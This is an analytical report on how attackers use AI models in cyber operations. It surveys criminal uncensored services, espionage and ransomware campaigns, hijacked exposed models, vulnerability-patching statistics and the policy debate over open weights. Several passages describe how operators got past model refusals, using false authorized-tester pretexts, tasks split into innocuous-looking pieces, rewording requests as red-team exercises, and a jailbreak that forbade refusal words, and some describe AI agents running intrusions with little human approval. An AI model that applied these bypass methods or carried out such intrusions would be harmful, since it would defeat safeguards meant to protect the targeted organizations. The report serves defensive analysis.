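Several months before the first WhiteRabbitNeo model appeared, criminals were selling a chatbot that didn't refuse requests. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a service advertised on a hacking forum that wrote persuasive fraudulent emails. According to SlashNext, its developer had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-J, had never trained it to refuse, so it had no refusals to strip. WormGPT's developer closed the service that August after it attracted press attention.

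### Criminal AI services

*Malla*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Zilong Lin and colleagues, examined 212 criminal services and products built on language models. The researchers found eight models and 182 jailbreak prompts behind them. Some sellers ran open models with few or no refusals. Others added a jailbreak to their customers' requests and passed them to mainstream hosted models, such as OpenAI's. Sellers who rely on a jailbreak lose their product whenever the provider blocks the prompt. Sellers with open models avoid that problem, but they have to pay for computing power and usually offer a weaker model.

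Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original service ended. In 2025 the security news site The Record reported that researchers at Cato Networks had examined new versions and concluded that the sellers had adapted existing models rather than building their own. The researchers traced one version to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and another to Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Because both were sold as WormGPT, customers would have thought they were buying much the same thing.

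Some sellers also lie about which model they are running. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI for generating malware, but Aktagon's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a summary of research by Google's threat intelligence group, reports that it relied on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude passwords.

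An advertisement for an "uncensored" service is weak evidence that anyone is using a stripped model. The security company Resecurity first identified an uncensored assistant called DIG AI in September 2025, and Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports Resecurity's view that the tool had become popular among criminals. An assistant described this way could be either a stripped open model or a jailbroken hosted one.

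Of the reported services, Luciferus is the most likely to use a stripped model. The security company Sophos found it for sale on the Exploit forum on August 24, 2026. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed the model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. It also judged that Luciferus ran an uncensored model locally rather than relying on a jailbreak of a mainstream provider's model.

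Luciferus subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum and about $22 to $47 on the service's own website. Sophos asked the cheapest tier for a simple remote-control program for hacked computers and received source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test does not show whether it works. Free programs of this type have been available since Back Orifice, so a customer who got only this code would have gained little.

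Criminals seem to regard specialized services as one option among several. ReliaQuest, a security company that studied dark-web forums, found that people there mostly compare leading commercial models, uncensored open-weight models and smaller models, and now discuss purpose-built criminal models less often. It concluded that for most of them, abusing an existing model is far more realistic than building one. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analyzed more than 160 forum conversations about AI over seven months and found growing curiosity about it. Forum posts, like criminals' discussions of HexStrike AI, are better evidence of interest than of use.

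### Attacks with hosted models

The most detailed accounts of AI in real attacks concern hosted models. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group tried to enter about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

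The operators chose the targets and built a framework that gave Claude the work in pieces that each looked harmless. They told Claude that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign. Claude also sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret, which would have slowed the operators down.

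Claude still had its refusals, and the operators used false pretexts to get past them. Google has described similar methods, such as a user claiming to be a security expert auditing a router. But Anthropic's monitoring soon detected the activity, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organizations.

The September 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that by then every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the working method of the 2025 campaign. A Russian espionage operator targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote it until they didn't. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations. One of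 its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

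These attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models and attributes this partly to their stronger safeguards. This explanation fits the evidence that strict filters stop people who ask directly. However, Anthropic benefits from making this claim, and its finding covers only the abuse it noticed.

Some ransomware gangs also preferred to argue with a hosted model. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a server that affiliates of two gangs, INC and The Gentlemen, had left open to the internet. The security company SOCRadar found logs there of 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. A person wrote the instructions for each victim and approved each step, and the AI carried out the intrusion. The affiliates targeted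 an estimated 62 organizations.

In October 2026, four months after GLM-5.2 came out, SOCRadar reported on an operator who reached commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request as an authorized red-team exercise instead of switching to another model. The operator either did not know that some open models would have complied at once or found rewording easier than running one.

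Stripping would have saved this operator some rewording, but the refusals evidently did not prevent the attacks.

### Attacks with open models

In July 2025 Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary open-weight AI model, during the attack and ran the commands it got back. These commands gathered information about the infected computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence.

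LameHug did not need a stripped model, because a request to list a computer's files doesn't look malicious. It also didn't gain the privacy that an open model can offer, because it reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which could have logged the requests or cut off access. The commands Qwen generated were simple enough that a programmer could have written them into the malware in advance.

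In a second example, the security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used a local copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious code. Researchers at New York University then said it was a prototype they had built for a study. PromptLock was therefore not an attack and, as with Villager, finding the file did not show that it had been used against anyone.

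Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operators of a Chinese espionage campaign built Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4-Pro into the core of their attacks. The campaign became public in August 2026, and researchers at the company Hunt found the attackers' scripts, logs and stolen source code in an open directory. The security company Deepwatch, in what appears to be an account of the same campaign, says the attackers used DeepSeek for reasoning tasks that Claude's restrictions would have blocked. They told Claude it was an authorized tester and used it to run commands on hacked machines and build phishing sites.

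In this case, an open model helped attackers get more from a closed one. The operators could use both Claude, which was more capable, and DeepSeek, which refused less. But neither account describes DeepSeek as refusal-stripped, and the operators could have used DeepSeek's hosted service, so the campaign does not show that they ran the model privately.

Cisco Talos goes further and says that state-sponsored groups banned from leading hosted models "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". It does not name the groups, the models or any resulting attack, so the statement can't be counted as a documented case. The move is plausible, because a banned group loses its account but keeps its skills. In the Chinese campaign, however, a group with access to an open model kept using Claude as well.

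### Hijacked and unidentified models

Some attackers hijack other people's AI models instead of paying for a hosted model or running their own. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 an attack program sent it a complete set of instructions. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the program was designed to use whatever model it found to plan and run further attacks. The instructions were to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

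The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing, and the attacker stays anonymous and has no account to lose. The program looked for private model servers that their owners had left open and for gateways to companies' paid accounts. The models it found could be strict or permissive, so it included a jailbreak that forbade words such as "illegal" and "I can't". Researchers had earlier found hundreds of open models on servers with their guardrails removed, and these would be especially convenient because they would need no jailbreak. A defender who runs a stripped model therefore has to secure it as carefully as any other attack tool.

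Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period. Most came from people or programs looking for models or trying stolen keys, so the figure measures demand for other people's models, not the number of attacks. Because the decoy did not carry out the instructions, Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not whether they had succeeded elsewhere.

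Stolen keys to hosted models serve the same purpose. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's tool rotated among the keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to a victim's keys during a break-in.

In other cases the model is unknown. On December 1, 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at an internet provider by someone using CyberStrikeAI, a penetration-testing platform similar to HexStrike AI. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruder was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered. The intruder also placed hidden control programs on three more servers within 13 minutes.

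Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the hacked machines had contacted a server that displayed the tool's control page. Microsoft said this did not establish how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The attacker used mostly familiar techniques but adapted quickly. For example, when direct connections failed, the attacker built a route through another internal machine within minutes. ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued the tool in late November because criminals were abusing it.

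| Kind of model | Reported cases | How investigators identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped open model | Luciferus, possibly | Sophos's low-confidence judgment |
| Open model that was never trained to refuse | The original WormGPT | SlashNext's account of the service |
| Ordinary open model | LameHug; DeepSeek's part in the Chinese campaign | Requests inside the malware; files on the attackers' server |
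| Jailbroken hosted model | The 2025 espionage campaign; the cases Anthropic disrupted in 2026; the ransomware affiliates | The provider's records; logs on the attackers' server |
| Whatever model is exposed | The program that contacted Symantec's decoy | The program's instructions |
| Unknown | CyberStrikeAI attack; DIG AI | Not identified |

### What investigators can see

The table has far more evidence about hosted models than about stripped ones, but that does not mean attackers prefer hosted models. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign in detail because every request passed through its servers. If the same group had run GLM-5.3 on its own hardware, no provider would have had logs. The victims would have seen only the intrusion, which can look much the same whether a person, a hosted model or a local model directed it.

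An invented example shows how much unequal detection could distort the count. Suppose investigators publish 20 attacks that used hosted models and one that used a locally run model. If outsiders learn about one in five of the hosted cases and one in 100 of the local ones, there were 100 attacks of each kind. If they learn about only one in 500 of the local ones, attacks with local models outnumbered attacks with hosted models five to one. Nobody knows the detection rates, so the number of published cases can't show which kind of attack is more common.

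Even a provider sees only part of an operation. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could observe only the use of Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly used several models. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said this left his team with "just a glimpse" of each operation's activity, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Attackers also hide signs of AI use. One scam network had ChatGPT remove the dashes that readers associate with AI writing.

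Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as its most notable and novel, so a rise in the number or severity of published cases may partly reflect better detection or a different selection.

Evidence that investigators obtain without a provider's help is less distorted. SOCRadar and Hunt found their cases on servers that attackers had left open, CERT-UA examined malware, and Symantec set a trap. An attacker running a stripped model could make the same mistakes and leave behind logs or a program that called a local model. So far, these cases mostly involve hosted or borrowed models: the ransomware affiliates used OpenRouter, the Chinese group used Claude alongside DeepSeek, LameHug used Hugging Face's service, and the program Symantec caught was looking for other people's models.

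This is modest evidence that private use of stripped models in serious attacks was still uncommon at the time. Only a few such cases have been found, and people careless enough to leave a server open may also be the least likely to set up their own hardware. Some of the cases predate the most capable open models.

Nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, according to Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities. He said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that someone should build statistical models to estimate that use, and that no part of the US government was tracking these signals together.

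### Lambert's reading: no sudden change

In October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that people had exaggerated the danger of open models. In April, Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, and Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open model of similar ability. More than a month after its weights came out, he found little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the number of incidents would have risen, but as "an acceleration" rather than a sudden jump in risk.

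Lambert saw this as a test of the warnings about open models. If the warnings were right, those models should cause substantial harm of a kind not seen before AI, by crippling essential computer systems. Investigators may never learn which model an intruder used, which weakens the test, but a long failure of hospitals or power grids would still be obvious.

The test is weaker for harm that is harder to notice. Victims of espionage may not discover an intrusion for months, and companies that pay a ransom often don't disclose it. A month is also a short time for criminals to obtain the hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.3 and build an operation around it. Low harm would not show that stripping is harmless, because it could equally mean that few attackers had used open models of any kind.

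Later that month, so many serious flaws were disclosed, including some in PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab, that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

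He still thought that finding flaws was only one step towards harm. He pointed out that a criminal using the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 would also have to put it on a website and get people to visit. The October disclosures fit that caution because they count reported flaws, not attacks. Flaws are often reported so that the maker can fix them, and defenders may have found many of these.

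### Saxe's reading: several bottlenecks at once

Saxe had reached a more alarming conclusion about a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Axios reported similar worries among other researchers, who thought the model made advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe focused less on cost than on secrecy. An attacker who used a hosted model had to keep creating fake accounts and finding prompts that worked, and the provider's logs could still reveal the attacker's methods and targets later. Saxe thought this risk had helped limit criminals' use of AI agents, and that a capable model on private hardware removed it.

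He also argued that most cybercrime is not held back by any single task, so an agent that helps with many tasks could change it more than a tool for one. He listed four kinds of work:

- running an intrusion from start to finish, with one person supervising a team of agents
- writing malware, the systems that control it, and small programs for a particular job
- finding zero-days and building reliable exploits for them
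- keeping up long romance or investment scams in natural language, with little supervision

This argument concerns skilled labor, which Slayton found to be the main cost of the Stuxnet operation. If an agent did only the first job, a gang might still lack working exploits, and if it did only the third, the gang might lack people to use them. Improving several jobs at once shifts the bottleneck less than improving one, and raises the total number of attacks more.

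Most of what Saxe describes, including the secrecy, comes from releasing the weights, and GLM-5.2 rarely refused exploit work even with its refusals intact. He treats removing refusals as trivial further training. Removing them would probably help attackers most with scams, where the prompt has to make the intended deception explicit, and with unattended intrusions, which a single refusal could halt.

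Events since June fit part of Saxe's argument. He expected a criminal market in private access to open models, and Luciferus went on sale two months later, though Sophos could not confirm what it ran on. His claim that logging deters attackers fits less well. Saxe (2026) wrote in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. Anthropic's cases show state services and criminals relying heavily on closed models through August, some using stolen keys as cover. Logging may still have deterred other attackers, who would not appear in Anthropic's cases.

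Running a large model is also harder than downloading it. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2 would need eight H200s, which are expensive data-center processors, although compressed versions would need less. A commenter on his essay was surprised that criminals had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models as they had Claude Code. The commenter suggested that the models were hard to deploy and that outside hosts might monitor their use.

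By July 1, Saxe himself was writing that "the sky is not falling". Attackers were using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding, but he thought defenders could gain more from it. In the ChinaTalk interview, he added that attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws, while defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. He still worried about private agents, but he proposed getting better models to defenders rather than trying to keep models from attackers.

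### What each reading predicts

Lambert and Saxe both expect more attacks, so a rising number of incidents would not show which of them is right. They differ over how much private agents would change. Lambert expects attacks to grow along existing lines and cause expensive repairs without crippling public infrastructure. Saxe expects small crews to run many intrusions at once, scammers to keep up far more conversations, and criminals to start buying private AI services as they now buy malware. In June, Saxe wrote that attackers would probably have a breakthrough with agents, likely within the year, like the one software developers had with Claude Code.

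If he is right and skilled attackers move to private models, providers will see fewer of them and may report less misuse even as the number of victims rises. A fall in reported abuse of hosted models could therefore mean either that safeguards are working or that attackers have switched to private models.

The newest incidents are fast and large. In early December, the security company CloudSEK described a campaign that stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from over 400 organizations, including Harvard University and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that CloudSEK got into some of the attacker's servers and recovered a log covering ten days. The attacker automated the work with six AI tools, each with its own role.

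A campaign on that scale is close to what Saxe predicted, especially if a small group ran it. But the attacker broke in through React2Shell, a flaw that had been public for a year, and then used long-established methods of stealing passwords. The intruder at the internet provider also used mostly familiar techniques, only faster, which is closer to the acceleration Lambert expected. Neither case has been tied to a stripped model, and both attackers could have used ordinary or hosted models.

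## Can defenders fix flaws faster than attackers use them?

The attacker who stole secrets from more than 400 organizations got in through React2Shell, a flaw that had been public for a year. Nobody needed an AI model to find it by then, and the victims could have installed a patch. Finding a flaw is only the first step toward fixing it, and a freely available model speeds up some later steps much more than others.

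### From flaw to fix

Someone who finds a flaw in a free software library has to confirm that it is real, often with a proof of concept, and report it to the library's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it. Companies that build the library into their products then have to release new versions, and their customers have to install them.

Maintainers sometimes add a fix to a project's main code but not to a released version (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers too. Once a patch arrives, a security team still has to work out whether the flaw is exploitable on its own systems, decide how urgent it is, test the change and deploy it safely, according to Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace (quoted in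 Sivesind, 2026, *Alert*).

| Step | How a model helps defenders | How it helps attackers | What still slows defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches their code | Searches any code they can get | Little |
| Confirming | Builds a proof of concept | Builds the same proof, then an exploit | People to check the results |
| Reporting | Drafts the report | Not needed | Maintainers' time to read it |
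| Patching | Drafts the patch | Works backwards from the patch to the flaw | Review and testing |
| Installing | Helps test the update | Looks for machines without it | Approval, downtime, forgotten equipment |

Refusals matter most to defenders when they are confirming a flaw, because the strictest hosted models in CyberDualEval wrote no proofs of concept. A maintainer can use an ordinary open model instead, without stripping its refusals. Attackers who work backwards from patches don't need a stripped model either, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't help defenders get a hospital's permission to restart its servers.

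### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each vulnerability a number, had added more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a slightly lower count of 97,664 by November 14, about twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025.

The number of advisories in Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster. Cisco Talos counted 1,415 in October, up from an average of about 100 a month before June (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415.

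VulnCheck, a company that catalogs flaws seen in real attacks, puts the share of recorded flaws that attackers use near 1.4%. If that share holds while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of flaws attackers use also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. Defenders then have twice as many dangerous flaws to fix and have to pick them out of twice as many records.

The actual increase has been smaller because the share fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% by the first half of 2026, according to *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for The Record.

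| Who counted | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | One year to the next | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | Doubled between January and August | Monthly average about two thirds above 2025 |

In all three counts, attackers exploited more flaws than before, but the number of CVE records grew faster. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of records. Records grew partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which has no effect on attacks. Exploitation also lags, so attackers may not exploit many of this year's flaws until later years.

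So far, attackers do not seem unusually drawn to flaws that AI finds. Garrity checked 1,061 of these flaws against VulnCheck's catalog and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. He concluded that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. However, his sample favors that conclusion because it includes only reported flaws, so it misses any that an attacker finds with a private model and keeps secret.

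### How long do defenders have?

Among flaws that attackers used, Garrity found that the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share attacked on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, close to his figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The shorter median therefore probably reflects quicker attacks on flaws more than a month old, or fewer attacks on very old ones.

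The growth in attacks seems to come mostly from flaws that already have a patch. Google's researchers attributed the 2026 increase to the rapid use of such flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare software versions, patches and announcements because this is easier than finding new flaws. Attackers also have more published code to start from, though much of it is useless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the number it curated in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI were common for prominent flaws, and many of the pages VulnCheck rejected contained no exploit code.

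VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) sorts 495 exploited flaws by the time between publication and the first evidence of an attack. These times give a rough idea of how much faster patching helps defenders. If a patch is available on the day of publication, the time an organization takes to install it determines how many of these flaws it would have closed before the first known attack.

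| Time taken to install the patch | Exploited flaws closed before the first known attack |
|---|---|
| Same day | 77% |
| One month | 61% |
| One year | 30% |
| Two years | 19% |

A given defender usually has more time to fix a flaw than these figures suggest, because the first known victim is usually somebody else. But attacks may also begin earlier than the figures show, since attackers may use a flaw for some time before anyone notices.

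In Kenna's older figures, organizations took from about 22 to about 900 days to fix half of their flaws, depending on the vendor. A June 2026 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix a flaw. Cornelißen explains that the deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. In the worst cases, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in.

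### Glasswing's unfinished repairs

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders a strong model early. According to Sivesind, its trusted partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Ozment and Schechter had found in 2006 that the rate of discovery of flaws in OpenBSD was declining, but old flaws still remained.

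Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, so outsiders can see what happens to those flaws, but not what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, mostly unchecked | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
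| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The biggest delays come from people having to check the results, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Of the 5,087 reported flaws, only 1,862 had gone through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, and some of these may be false alarms. It also lacked the capacity to report many flaws it had confirmed.

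Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted totals of 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Many of the flaws counted in November had been reported recently, so the final share will probably be higher.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, despite thousands reported. Anthropic's count is 629 because, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, it includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's number is the better measure of patches. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsher tone. Neither figure measures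 how many users installed the patches.

The head start was over by the end of August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. On September 8, the ledger listed 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Even if the real number of patches was about three times higher, as it was in November, most of the flaws Claude had found in open-source software were probably still unpatched when attackers could download a model of similar ability. Some of the findings were false alarms or minor bugs, so the number of dangerous unpatched flaws was smaller.

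More encouragingly, different people now often find the same flaw. The ledger listed 1,654 findings as duplicates by November. VulnCheck counts these duplicates as a failure, and they do waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders with different tools keep finding the same flaws, they are probably also finding some of the flaws that attackers would find. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected such overlap to favor defenders.

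Z.ai has a smaller counterpart to Glasswing. When it announced GLM-5.3, it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, Axios reported. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Z.ai's figure counts discoveries rather than fixes, so the fixes may face the same delays. Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks, but most organizations need longer than that just to install a patch after it has been written.

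### Which defenders can keep up?

Large software makers with paid security staff are in the best position to fix flaws before attackers use them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high in severity. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla has engineers to check such reports and automatic updates to deliver the fixes. Even so, GLM-5.3 could build its exploits before most users got the fixes.

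A large company that uses software but doesn't make it has staff to sort through Microsoft's 1,415 advisories, but it may delay updates to test them. A small firm that leaves automatic updates on could be protected sooner. Small organizations are worse off when they depend on specialized software they have to update themselves.

OpenEMR, a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, shows how little time defenders may have. On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws and put deliberately vulnerable copies online as decoys. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. They probably learned where to look from the announcement. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses, and intruders stole database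 passwords and installed hidden ways back in. None of the flaws appeared in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, so the catalog would not have warned a clinic that used it to decide what to patch.

Volunteer-run projects have trouble earlier, when the reports arrive. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to design patches. According to Cornelißen, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. By VulnCheck's count, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published Anthropic reports, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. On October 26, curl began taking reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help with them, but this also shows attackers the flaws before there is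 a patch.

Maintainers would have less to do if reports were better checked before being sent. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that verifies each finding and attaches a demonstration of the flaw. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports, compared with 12% for Anthropic, though the service covers only 15 projects. Strict hosted models refuse to write such demonstrations, so a defender with an open model may get more flaws fixed.

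Operators of industrial equipment and connected devices are probably the slowest to fix flaws. John Gallagher, of the device security company Viakoo, told Sivesind that free attack models will do the most damage there, because owners often don't know which cameras, door controls and heating systems they have, and rarely patch them. Gallagher sells a remedy, and he gave no figures. But a factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and a model can't shorten that stop by much. However, attacks on such machinery can require knowledge available only on site, as Stuxnet did, so slow patching doesn't necessarily lead to frequent sabotage.

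### What this means for the share fixed in time

In the formula for usable flaws, f is the share of the flaws defenders find that they fix in time. Evidence from 2026 suggests f varies by product. It may be high for a browser that updates itself and close to zero for a camera that no one maintains, even if everyone has the same AI model.

The hypothetical tool raised the share of flaws attackers find from 30% to 50% and the share defenders find from 40% to 60%. If f stays the same, attackers gain. The table shows how far f has to rise for defenders to break even, first if one side finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other finds it, and then if defenders find every flaw that attackers find.

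| Invented defender | f before the tool | f needed, unrelated finds | f needed, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely patches in time | 10% | 71% | 46% |
| Patches half in time | 50% | 87% | 70% |
| Patches nearly everything in time | 90% | Cannot break even | 94% |

Overlap makes the defenders' task much easier, and running the same model as attackers may increase it. With full overlap, the best defender needs only a small improvement, which faster patch writing and testing might provide. The worst defender must fix more than four times its previous share of flaws, and a model alone won't provide the staff for that. A strong model available to everyone therefore probably helps well-run organizations stay as secure as they are or become more secure, while poorly run ones become easier to attack.

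Removing refusals from the model would barely change these figures as long as ordinary open models build exploits without refusing. Refusals affect f only when they stop a defender from confirming or patching a flaw.

Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a computer verifies line by line. If it rules out a certain kind of error, an attacker with the same model gains nothing by searching for one. Such proofs used to take a lot of labor. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

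Each proof covers only what is in its specification. For example, one shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A proof also doesn't protect users of an older version with a bug until they install the repaired one. The 123 libraries are also far fewer than the 680 projects in which Anthropic has reported flaws.

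Cisco Talos expects the surge in recorded flaws to level off once AI has searched through the old code. That would help defenders who patch the flaws AI finds, but only if programmers, and the models that now write much of their code, add new flaws more slowly than old ones are removed.

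## Which measures could help defenders more than attackers?

To help defenders more than attackers, developers and governments have tried giving defenders early access to models, making refusals harder to remove, and restricting who may publish or host models. Most of these measures depend on controlling access, which nobody can do once a model's weights are public.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a provider checks who its customers are and gives approved ones a less restricted hosted model. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Baptista and Chen report that only vetted organizations can use it. Tom Uren's cybersecurity policy newsletter *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) mentions a similar OpenAI project, Daybreak, for leading security firms and researchers. A provider can let only approved users write exploits,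 and can withdraw permission from those who abuse it.

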